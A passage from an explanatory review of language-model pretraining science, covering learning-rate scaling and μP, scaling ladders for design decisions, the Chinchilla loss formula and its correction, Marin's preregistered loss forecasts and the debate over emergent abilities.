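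The team also found that a longer warmup made models less sensitive to the learning rate, and that adding layers to models increased this sensitivity faster than widening them did. Sensitivity rose with size even in models with QK-norm.

### Two failures found by extrapolation

Wortsman and colleagues also tried to predict an instability in a model they had not yet trained. They recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer at step 2,000, and every run in which it exceeded 10,000 later diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve of this logit against model size. The curve for a learning rate of 0.01 implied that the logit would exceed 10,000 in a 4.8-billion-parameter model without QK-norm. They trained that model, and it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value.

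The second case was a problem they hadn't been looking for. Gradients shrank as models grew and as the learning rate rose, and were approaching $10^{-8}$, the usual value of Adam's constant $\varepsilon$. When gradients fall below $\varepsilon$, the weights almost stop changing. In a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, lowering $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss and kept the gradients from collapsing, while raising it to $10^{-6}$ made the run diverge. The result supports Molybog and colleagues' advice to make $\varepsilon$ smaller.

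These are good predictions, but they concern learning rates far above normal. In its June 2026 report *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI gives a peak learning rate of 0.0002 for a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion active parameters. That is a fiftieth of the rate in the first prediction. Microsoft AI used QK-norm, citing Wortsman and colleagues among others, but left $\varepsilon$ at $10^{-8}$.

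*Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) refines the method by dividing a similar sensitivity measure by the width of the learning-rate range on a logarithmic scale, so that wide and narrow searches can be compared. The threshold of 10,000 is also less general than it seemed, since Zhang and colleagues found that noisy data could make models diverge when the largest logit was only about 1,800. In Su and colleagues' small-scale tests of number formats, larger models failed earlier in every format at the highest learning rate, as expected.

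A high learning rate doesn't reproduce every effect of size, however. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) finds that slingshots, a type of loss spike, are much more common at low learning rates, so a developer who only raised the rate would miss them. The biggest limitation is that Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence, while most of the trouble in K2-Horizon was sudden spikes.

### Scaling the learning rate with width

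Developers also need to choose the settings for the large run, above all the learning rate, and copying that rate from a small model often fails. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) shows this with a simple image classifier. As the network's width grew from 256 to 8,192 units, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold, and the narrowest network's best rate made the widest one perform very badly or diverge.

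A single unit in a hidden layer shows why. It adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

$$h=\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_jx_j$$

If the loss changes at rate $\delta$ as $h$ changes, the gradient for weight $w_j$ is $\delta x_j$. Adam largely ignores the size of this gradient and moves the weight by about $\eta$ against its sign. On the same input, the change in $h$ is therefore

$$\Delta h\approx-\eta\,\text{sign}(\delta)\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_j|$$

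Every term in the change to $h$ has the same sign, so the change grows in proportion to the layer's width, $n$. With inputs of average size 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, one step changes $h$ by about 0.26 at width 256 and by 8.2 at width 8,192. The usual initialisation keeps $h$ itself near 1 at both widths, because the starting weights are random and their contributions partly cancel. The step is therefore a small adjustment in the narrow layer, but in the wide layer it is about eight times as large as $h$. Dividing the wide layer's learning rate by 32, the ratio of the widths, brings the change back to 0.26.

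Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, applies this reasoning to the whole network. For Adam, the learning rates of the hidden and output layers fall in proportion to $1/n$. The embeddings keep the same learning rate at every width, because the model looks up one row for each token instead of adding up $n$ terms. μP also makes the starting weights of the output layer smaller and divides attention logits by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. A developer can then tune a narrow model and copy its settings to a wide one.

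In the main test, settings tuned on a model with 40 million parameters were used to train a 6.7-billion-parameter model, which beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the pretraining. Some settings, including weight decay, didn't carry over. The evidence that settings carry over when the batch size, training time or number of layers changes was purely experimental.

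The theory behind μP covers infinitely wide networks. Developers train finite ones, so they need to know how quickly the best settings converge as width grows, and *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't predict this. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths came in 2026 and covers only linear networks.

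*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) lists assumptions in the derivation of μP that fail in practice, such as that training takes few steps relative to the model's width $n$ and that the dataset doesn't grow with the model. The paper also tests all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and a standard setup that lowers every layer's learning rate as $1/n$. Nearly all of μP's benefit came from its higher learning rate for the embeddings. The standard setup lowers that rate too, which made training unstable in wide models. Restoring it made the standard setup's hyperparameters transfer about as well as μP's.

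In Wortsman and colleagues' models, μP kept the best learning rate constant across sizes, but it didn't lower the loss or the sensitivity to learning rate. Even with μP, the models needed QK-norm to train stably at high learning rates.

### Fitting a rule for the learning rate

The rival approach does without the theory. Developers find the best learning rate for several small models and training lengths, then fit a formula of the form

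$$\eta^*=k\,N^{a}D^{b}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $k$, $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted it to mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. They found $a=-0.22$ and $b=-0.35$, so doubling the model's size lowers the best rate by 14% and doubling the data lowers it by 22%.

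They compared this rule with an extended version of μP by training models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The fitted rule gave better benchmark scores at both sizes. After a final phase on better data, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with the fitted rule scored 43.5% on a general knowledge test, compared with 42.2% for the μP version. The margin is small, but the fitted rule was also ahead at earlier points in training.

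QK-norm may be part of the reason. μP is meant to stop values inside the network from blowing up as it widens. In Zhou and colleagues' models, the values didn't blow up even with standard settings until they removed QK-norm from the calculation of the attention logits. They also found that the values changed more as training went on than as models grew, and the original theory of μP covers only growth in width. Unlike Kalra and Barkeshli, they found that giving the embeddings their own learning rate made almost no difference. The two sets of models differ too much to tell why the results disagree.

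Fitted rules can also fail. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on models with 22 million to 707 million parameters, trained on 5 to 100 billion tokens. The formula above is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the best measured learning rates curved upwards at larger scales, so extrapolation gave a rate that was too low. In the worst case reported, the extrapolated rate was about half the best value, and the largest model would have needed 17% more computing to make up for it.

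Replacing the learning rate with the effective learning rate, which measures how far each step turns the direction of the weights, improved the fit. Because of normalisation layers, the output depends on the direction of most weight matrices but not their length, and a step of a given size turns a long set of weights less than a short one. The table gives the extra computing that the 707-million-parameter model would have needed with each method, when the runs used for the fit totalled about a fifth of the full run's length or size.

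| Runs used for the fit | Learning rate | Effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, full training length | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| Full-sized model, shorter training | 8.7% | 1.3% |

The most accurate method is of limited use for a frontier run because it requires training the full-sized model at several learning rates. Trying ten rates, each at a fifth of the cost of a full run, would cost as much as two full runs.

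### How much tuning do small models need?

Small models also have to be tuned well, and Lourie and colleagues found that this takes far more effort than researchers usually put in. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, choosing the best run at each size from a random search over hyperparameters. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to estimate one, and with 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly. It accurately predicted the loss of larger models only with 256 configurations per size.

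Testing 256 configurations at each of four model sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters would take about a third of the compute of a single run with a billion parameters. This assumes that data grow in proportion to parameters, so that compute grows with the square of model size and the billion-parameter run takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

Larger models needed fewer random tries to find a good configuration. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries on the larger model therefore give the same 73% chance of finding such a configuration as 16 tries on the smaller one.

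Wortsman and colleagues found that sensitivity rises with size, which seems to contradict this result, but they measured sensitivity differently. They averaged the loss over learning rates as high as 0.3, so a few runs that diverge can dominate the average. Lourie and colleagues counted how many settings come close to the best. A larger model can have more good settings and still diverge at a learning rate that works for a smaller one. A slightly wrong learning rate therefore matters less in a large run, provided it is too low rather than too high.

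### How Microsoft decides whether to adopt a change

Tuned baselines let a lab compare a proposed change with its current recipe at several sizes. Microsoft AI does this with a family of models it calls a scaling ladder, which ranges from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters. The number of layers determines almost everything else about each model, including its width. For most design changes, the team trains models on 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 865 in the final run.

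The team scores the models by their loss on nearly 40 private collections of text, with half the weight on code. To turn a difference in loss into something easier to judge, it first fits a scaling law to the current recipe:

$$L=f(C)=A\,C^{-\alpha}+E$$

where $C$ is the training cost, $E$ is the loss that no amount of computing removes, and $A$ and $\alpha$ come from the fit. If a model with the proposed change costs $C'$ and reaches loss $L'$, its efficiency gain is

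$$\text{EG}=\frac{f^{-1}(L')}{C'}$$

The gain is the computing the old recipe would need to reach the same loss, divided by the computing the new one used. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the change lowers the part of the loss above $E$ by 2.6%. The old recipe would need $(1/0.974)^{10}\approx1.3$ times the computing to match it, so the gain is 1.3.

How a gain changes from small models to larger ones matters as much as its size, because Microsoft AI finds that the benefits of new designs and datasets often shrink as compute increases. A change that brings a 30% gain on the smallest model, 20% on the next and 10% on the one after may be worthless in the final run. If a change passes, the team adds it to the recipe and tests the next change against the updated version.

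The result of a comparison can also depend on whether efficiency is measured by arithmetic operations or training time. The team's current design alternates mixture-of-experts layers with ordinary ones. The team tested this against a design with experts in every layer, including one expert that processes every token. The alternative had a gain of 1.03 when measured by arithmetic operations, but only 0.82 by training time because the chips ran it less efficiently. The team kept the alternating layers.

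### When the ranking changes with scale

A ladder is useful only if the option that does better in small models also does better in the large run. Microsoft AI saw this ranking reverse in an earlier generation of models. The team compared two mixtures of training data, one with about 50% code and the other with much more science and technology text. On models with 5 billion active parameters, the science-heavy mixture did better on a held-out science test, as intended. The team then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy model led at first, but about halfway through training the code-heavy one overtook it on the science test and stayed ahead.

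Microsoft AI suspects that two sources of good science text helped the smaller model a great deal but were too repetitive to keep improving the larger one. These sources contained many near-duplicates and made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. The team doesn't report a test without them.

An experiment on repeated data makes the explanation more plausible. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in a model with 35 million parameters, repeating Wikipedia-derived text 36 times gave a lower loss than repeating it 24 times. In a model slightly more than twice as large, with 80 million parameters, the ranking reversed, and the loss was lower with 24 repetitions by 0.139, a large difference.

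Discovering the reversal at Microsoft took two large runs, and stopping them a quarter of the way through would have given the wrong answer. Each run used about $2.8\times10^{24}$ operations (estimated at six per parameter per token), more than the main pretraining of the largest K2-Horizon model.

Microsoft AI now limits each dataset to eight repetitions and tests data on the ladder. It shrinks the datasets for these tests so that a short run repeats them as often as a long run would. It also retrained its best few data mixtures with 2.8 times as much compute, and the same mixture came out best. This check is limited, because the jump to the final run is much larger.

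*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) suggests training the proxies with very low learning rates, a remedy that takes less compute. At those rates, rankings of datasets carried over to larger models much more reliably. But the small runs would probably still miss an effect like the one Microsoft AI suspects unless they also repeat the data as often as the large run will.

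Short experiments can also hide instability. Wortsman and colleagues found that halving or doubling the number of steps barely changed their models' sensitivity, but their default recipe included z-loss, which prevents the kind of divergence that Chen and colleagues later found only in longer runs. A recipe without z-loss could easily look stable in a short test and then diverge in a longer run.

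Larger models aren't always less stable to train. K2-Horizon's 7-billion-parameter model needed more rollbacks than its 32-billion-parameter one, and Marin's 32-billion-parameter run had loss spikes while its 8- and 70-billion-parameter runs were stable. A smooth curve fitted through model sizes would not have predicted either pattern.

### Is poor tuning to blame?

Lourie and colleagues argue that bad tuning led many researchers to conclude that models below about 100 million parameters are too small to guide decisions about larger ones. In their view, researchers compared an accidental mixture of good and bad settings, found no pattern, and blamed the size of the models.

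As a demonstration, they tested whether a transformer's normalisation layers should come before or after the main operation in each block, a question that had taken the field almost three years to settle. They trained models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using less compute in total than five runs with a billion parameters. Placing the layers before the operation worked better at these sizes and was much easier to tune, which agrees with modern practice.

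The demonstration is encouraging, but the team already knew the answer, and the curves alone didn't establish it. The extrapolated curves eventually favored the older placement at sizes beyond the tested range if each design had its own estimate of the lowest possible loss, but never did if both shared one estimate. Estimates of this lowest loss varied widely even between repeated fits to the same design, each based on 128 runs at each of four sizes. Careful tuning therefore doesn't remove the statistical error of a long extrapolation, and Lourie and colleagues advise comparing designs near the sizes tested.

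Poor tuning explains Microsoft's reversal less well. The two mixtures differed only in their proportions of each source, so poor tuning would have had to favour one mixture early in the run and the other later. That is possible, because the best settings may depend on the data, but duplicated text is a simpler explanation. In any case, Lourie and colleagues recommend small experiments only for improving a model while the data stay fixed, and say that research on data probably needs other techniques.

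Laboratories extrapolate much further than Lourie and colleagues tested, even for design changes. Lourie and colleagues checked their law on models that used up to about 60 times as much compute as the largest one they fitted it to. Microsoft AI compared expert layers in models with up to 2.6 billion active parameters. At the usual length for such tests, training the largest of these models takes roughly a thousandth of the compute of the final run.

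## How accurately can the final loss be forecast?

Forecasting the final loss is harder than comparing two designs, because developers have to use small runs to predict a number rather than just a ranking, and the final run may need hundreds of times more compute than any of them. Even so, they predict the loss better than anything else. In one public test, a formula fitted to small models came within 0.2% of the loss of a model trained with about 300 times as much compute.

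### A formula for the loss

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted a formula to their losses:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is again the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because most sentences could reasonably continue in several ways. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited data. These two terms make up the reducible loss, and the exponents set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. With $\alpha=0.34$, doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by 21%.

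The published coefficients were $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the team then trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

$$L=1.69+\frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}}\approx1.69+0.083+0.163\approx1.94$$

These coefficients turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data for most of the runs from a published graph and refitted the formula. The original values fitted the data poorly because the fitting software had stopped before it found the best fit. The new values were $E=1.817$, $A=482$, $B=2{,}085$, $\alpha=0.348$ and $\beta=0.366$, which predict a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla.

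The two predictions for Chinchilla differ by only 2%, but the fits behind them divide the loss differently. In the original fit, more data could still lower the loss by 0.163. In the corrected fit, this figure is only 0.075, and most of the difference is counted as irreducible loss. For a model with 100 times the parameters and data, the original coefficients predict a loss of 1.75 and the corrected ones 1.85, a gap more than twice as large as for Chinchilla.

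The formula also does not account for overfitting or repeated data. For a fixed amount of data, it always predicts a lower loss for a larger model, but a model that is far too large for its data can overfit and do worse on new text. It counts a repeated token as new, so it could not have predicted the reversal that Microsoft AI blamed on repetitive science text.

### Fitting the formula at equal compute

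*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes scaling laws as essentially a way to decide how to divide compute between model size and data. Developers usually find the best division with an equal-compute sweep. They fix a compute budget per model and train models of several sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allows. Since compute is about $6ND$ for a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, a model three times as large gets a third of the tokens.

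The table shows what the corrected coefficients predict for a budget of $10^{21}$ FLOP.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 167 billion | 0.357 | 0.164 | 2.338 |
| 3 billion | 56 billion | 0.244 | 0.245 | 2.306 |
| 9 billion | 19 billion | 0.166 | 0.366 | 2.349 |

Developers train models of several sizes with the same compute budget. The smallest model has too few parameters to make full use of its data, and the largest has too little data. A graph of loss against model size forms a shallow valley, and its lowest point gives the best size for that budget. Developers repeat this at several budgets and draw one line through the best sizes and another through the lowest losses. They extend the second line to forecast the loss at a larger budget.

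The formula also gives the best division directly. At the lowest point, 1% more parameters must help exactly as much as 1% more tokens, which means that

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Combining this with $C=6ND$ shows that the best model size grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and the reducible loss falls as $C^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma=\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. With the corrected coefficients, the exponent for model size is 0.51 and $\gamma$ is 0.18. For Chinchilla, the two sides of the equation are then 0.028 and 0.027, so the model was almost exactly the right size for its budget. With the original coefficients, they are 0.028 and 0.046, which implies that a smaller model trained on more data would have done better.

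### Why two teams found different laws

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the best model size grows with compute as $C^{0.73}$, so most extra compute should go into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the exponent to near 0.5, so model size and data should grow equally fast. With 10,000 times as much compute, the best model would be about 830 times as large under the first rule and 100 times as large under the second.

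DeepMind tested the new rule by comparing Chinchilla with its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. The two runs used similar amounts of compute, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to differences in method. They reproduced the older result, then changed three things.

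One was that Kaplan and colleagues had left out the final layer's computation, which is a large share of the total in a small model. A model with 8 layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 26 million weights in its final layer and about 25 million in the rest of the network. In a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192, the final layer has less than 1% of the weights. Leaving it out therefore distorts the compute counts of the smallest models most, which makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

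The other two causes were that Kaplan and colleagues used the same number of warmup steps for every run, which took up much of the shortest runs, and did not tune the optimiser separately for each model size. With all three corrected, the results agreed closely with Hoffmann and colleagues' law. Porian and colleagues found that the learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, mattered little.

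Both teams had fitted smooth curves to many runs, so a good fit to small models did not guarantee a good extrapolation. The mistake had a smaller effect on loss than on model size, though, because loss changes slowly around the best size. In the table above, tripling the model from its best size raises the loss by less than 2%.

### How errors grow with distance

If the reducible loss falls with compute $C$ as $C^{-\gamma}$ and the fitted exponent is off by $\delta$, the forecast of reducible loss for a run with $r$ times as much compute is off by a factor of $r^{\delta}$. For $\delta=0.005$ and $r=300$, the factor is 1.029, an error of about 3%.

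| Error in the exponent | 10 times the compute | 300 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.2% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| 0.02 | 4.7% | 12% | 20% |

Errors therefore grow slowly with the distance extrapolated, provided the law keeps its form and $E$ is right. They are also smaller as a share of the total loss, because much of that total is $E$. If the reducible loss is a third of the total, a 3% error in the reducible loss is a 1% error in the total.

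A forecast within 1% is therefore less accurate than it sounds. With $\gamma=0.18$, lowering the reducible loss by 3% takes nearly a fifth more compute. A developer whose run misses its forecast by 1% has lost or gained the equivalent of about that much compute. An error of 0.2% corresponds to about 3 or 4% of the compute.

### Forecasts made before the result

A curve fitted after a run has finished is weak evidence that loss can be forecast, because researchers can adjust the method until it gives the right answer. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI partly avoided this problem by predicting GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any results from the run. The company fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It measured loss on its own code, which it had kept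 out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

But OpenAI published the forecast and the result together in a graph, without giving a number for the error. Outsiders have to trust its account of when it made the forecast and how many other forecasts it made.

Marin, the open project whose data faults are described above, publishes its forecasts in advance. It built the Delphi family of models partly for this purpose. A single recipe takes a compute budget and sets all the training choices, including model size, number of tokens and learning rate. The optimiser keeps most weight matrices at their initial length, so they don't need weight decay. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens, using about $10^{23}$ FLOP. Marin reports that this model's final loss was within 0.2% of the preregistered forecast. If the reducible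 loss was about a third of the total and the exponent was the only source of error, the forecast exponent was right to within about 0.001.

Marin also states that the forecast used 300 times less compute than the final run. This appears to refer to the largest of the 81 runs used in the fit, which took $3\times10^{20}$ FLOP, or about 1/330 of the final run's compute, according to figures in *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026). All 81 together must have used more than that, but less than a quarter of the final run's compute. Marin's sweep of optimiser settings contained another 3,737 runs, so the forecast depended on a lot of tuning at small scale.

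Mixture-of-experts models need their own scaling law, so forecasting the loss of one was a new test. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives a forecast of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. The actual loss was lower. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, puts it within 1% of the forecast, which means it was between about 2.23 and 2.252. The difference is still a forecasting error, even though the loss was better than expected, and it could be equivalent to almost a fifth of the compute.

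*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports a second mixture-of-experts run, for a model with 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. The model trained on 10 trillion tokens, ten times as many as the 129-billion-parameter model, and its final loss was also within 1% of the target. Neither run had a loss spike.

Marin then started a run about 25 times as large, with 535 billion parameters (23 billion of them active) and 18 trillion tokens. According to *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), an announcement from Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's engineers, the forecast came from runs 300 times smaller. The team planned to improve the model during training, so it expected the result to be at least as good as the forecast. During pretraining, which finished on 5 November 2026, the team updated the data mixture and increased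 the amount of text the model could take in at once from 4,000 tokens to 65,000. Those changes may have improved the model, but because of them the final loss is no longer a clean test of the original forecast.

The three runs that finished within 1% of Marin's forecasts each used about $10^{23}$ FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the compute for the main pretraining of the largest K2-Horizon model. They also come from one team that cares more than most about forecasting. Companies have little reason to publish their bad forecasts.

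### Can software learn to forecast training?

Li and Liu asked whether TabPFN, a general prediction program, could improve on a formula. TabPFN is a neural network trained on artificial tables. It takes a table of past training runs, with their settings and results, and predicts the result of a new run without further training. They fitted several methods to Delphi's 81 small runs and tested them on seven larger ones, measuring the error in each method's predictions of the loss on Paloma, a fixed collection of test texts.

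| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| TabPFN, correcting the three-term formula | 0.009 |
| Marin's own forecast | 0.018 |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 0.128 |
| The three-term formula alone | 0.149 |
| A language model fine-tuned to predict losses | 0.204 |

TabPFN's average error was half that of Marin's forecast, but TabPFN was much less accurate at the largest compute budget. Its error was 0.005 at $10^{21}$ FLOP (three runs), 0.006 at $10^{22}$ (three runs) and 0.032 at $10^{23}$ (one run). Marin reports an error of 0.2% for the largest run, which would be about 0.005. If both figures refer to the same test loss, Marin's forecast was several times closer in the longest extrapolation. Marin also made its forecast in advance, while Li and Liu already had the results.

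When TabPFN predicted the loss directly instead of correcting the formula, its average error rose to 0.053. In a separate collection of about 2,500 Marin runs with different sizes and optimiser settings, TabPFN's advantage was also largest within the range of model sizes in its data, where its error was less than a third of the formula's (0.008 compared with 0.029). For larger models, the errors were nearly equal (0.018 and 0.021). Learning from many runs seems to help much more with predicting the effect of settings than with predicting the loss of larger models.

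Li and Liu then forecast the loss of Marin's 535-billion-parameter run while it was still training. On 25 August 2026, when the run was not quite 4% complete, they froze a prediction based on four smaller runs and the first five test results from the large one. Over the next 14 results, up to about 15% of training, their average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for Marin's law. The law's error was about 2.5% of the loss, larger than the final error for the largest Delphi model or either earlier mixture-of-experts model, though predicting the loss early in a run is a different test from predicting the final loss.

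Most of TabPFN's advantage came from having data from the start of the run. When TabPFN was given only the four smaller runs, the only data Marin's law used, its error was 0.079. Its forecast for the final loss was 2.03, with a 90% interval from 1.85 to 2.46. The loss had already fallen to 2.25 after 15% of training, so the interval included final losses higher than the run had already reached.

Early results from a run don't always improve the forecast. On the seven larger Delphi runs, giving TabPFN the first fifth of each run cut its average error on the rest by 56%, but helped in only four of the seven. XGBoost did slightly better than TabPFN with the same information, and more than twice as well once both had seen 80% of the run.

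### Loss curves that coincide

A scaling law predicts a run's final loss, and small runs can also show what path the loss should take to get there. Qiu and colleagues showed in 2025 that the loss curves of models of different sizes can fall on top of one another after a simple rescaling. In *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), Bergsma and colleagues found that this also happens in families of language models trained with practical recipes. They divided each run's loss by its final loss and plotted the result against the fraction of the run completed, so every curve ends at 1.

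The curves coincide only if developers give every model the same number of tokens per parameter and the same shape of learning-rate schedule, and make updates fade over the same fraction of each run. AdamW multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, so the effect of an update fades over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. With $\eta=0.0003$ and $\lambda=0.1$, that is about 33,000 steps, or a third of a run of 100,000. In a run ten times as long with the same settings, it would be only a thirtieth, and the loss would follow a different path. Cutting the weight decay tenfold brings the fraction back to a third, so the curves coincide again.

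Bergsma and colleagues found that the curves coincide when these settings are also the best for the amount of data, so a family of models whose curves coincide is likely to be well tuned.

Real model families can easily fail to meet the conditions. K2-Horizon's 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, for example, trained on identical batches for the same number of steps, so the smaller model had more than four times as many tokens per parameter as the larger one. Their rescaled curves may therefore differ even if both runs were healthy.

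When the conditions do hold, engineers can use a small model's curve to detect problems in a large run. Suppose that at 40% of training the small model's loss was 1.08 times its final value, and the forecast for the large model's final loss is 2.00. The large model's loss should then be 2.16 at 40% of its own training. If it is 2.20, something may be wrong, even though an ordinary loss graph would show only a smooth decline.

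The final loss of the large run is a forecast, so a gap between its curve and the common curve can also mean that the forecast was wrong. A wrong forecast should put the whole curve too high or too low by a constant factor, while damage to the model should make the gap grow over time. Bergsma and colleagues used departures from the common curve to detect problems early while training their Celerity family of models. They also used the curve to stop unpromising tuning runs before the end.

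Such an alarm suits slow failures, and might have given early warning of Chen and colleagues' time-bomb divergences. It would be much less useful against sudden spikes like K2-Horizon's. Li and Liu found the same limitation when they used TabPFN to predict gradient norms. Its predictions followed the general decline but missed the individual spikes.

### What the accuracy depends on

These forecasts hold only for a fixed recipe, and a better recipe can shift the curve a long way. Hall credits Marin's mixture-of-experts recipe with a 6.7-fold theoretical gain in efficiency over the Delphi recipe, so Delphi's law would have greatly underestimated the 129-billion-parameter model. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports an even larger gap, with the company's model matching the base version of DeepSeek's larger V4 model on about a fiftieth of the compute. A forecast based on DeepSeek's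 curve would therefore have greatly underestimated what Magic could achieve with its compute.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that model families with different training recipes often scale similarly enough that a developer can predict a large model's loss from a single smaller model of the same design, using exponents borrowed from other families. This could help developers who can't afford a full sweep of smaller models.

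The data have to stay the same too. Li and Liu studied 950 runs that combined 25 training datasets with 14 model sizes. Size accounted for almost 98% of the variation in loss across all the runs, but among models of the same size, the dataset accounted for 99%. When the researchers hid which dataset each run had used, the forecast error for larger models rose from 0.018 to 0.112.

A forecast also applies only to a run that stays stable. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps, and Hall recalls that the team had to modify it heavily, most notably by adding QK-norm. After a change like that, the small runs no longer represent the model being trained.

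Marin's later runs were more stable partly because the team spent the month before the 535-billion-parameter launch looking for problems. Dial describes a numerical bug that made the size of the output layer's weights collapse about once in 10,000 steps, in one run out of ten. The team also found that one version of the recipe was much closer to failure than it seemed. At the planned learning rate for the embeddings, the largest gradient spike was about 6 times the median. Raising that rate by 20% increased the spike to 60 times the median, and raising it by 40% increased it to 700 times. The loss forecast would have been the same in all three cases, because the formula has no term for how close a run is to instability.

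Finally, the test text has to stay fixed. Dial warns against comparing the training losses of Marin's two earlier mixture-of-experts models, because one trained on more code, which is easier to predict. Different tokenisers cause a similar problem, because a model that splits text into longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Magic therefore measures loss in bits per byte of text. Dividing an ordinary loss by $\ln 2$ and by the average number of bytes per token converts it to this unit. A loss of 2.25 comes to 0.72 bits per byte with 4.5 bytes per token and 0.81 with 4 bytes per token, a difference of 12%.

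## Does the loss tell us what a model will be able to do?

A developer with an accurate loss forecast doesn't know what the finished model will be able to do. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and learning it cuts the average penalty on those tokens from 5 to 0.1. The overall loss then falls by about 0.00005, which is about a hundredth of the error in Marin's loss forecast for its largest Delphi model. To forecast abilities, developers also need to know how scores on particular tests change as models improve, and the evidence on that is much less consistent.

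### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores.

| Ability | Models | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
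|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | $2.3\times10^{22}$ |
| Maths word problems, helped by step-by-step reasoning | LaMDA | $1.3\times10^{23}$ |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | $3.1\times10^{23}$ |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | $3.1\times10^{23}$ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | $2.5\times10^{24}$ |

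These thresholds depend on the model as well as the task. On one arithmetic benchmark, Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before their scores rose.

The last row shows that experts can misread a flat curve. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the reason. PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design and about eight times the compute.

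In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is $p^{20}$. That is about 1% for $p=0.80$, 12% for $p=0.90$ and 82% for $p=0.99$. The model improves gradually, but its score stays near zero and then rises steeply. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), most of the curves became smooth when the three researchers replotted them with continuous measures, though the researchers accepted that some real jumps might exist.

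Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this. On six tasks where scores jumped suddenly, the loss on the correct answers was falling even in small models whose scores were close to random. But they pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a model to get a long answer entirely right. They also couldn't tell from the falling loss at what model size the score would jump.

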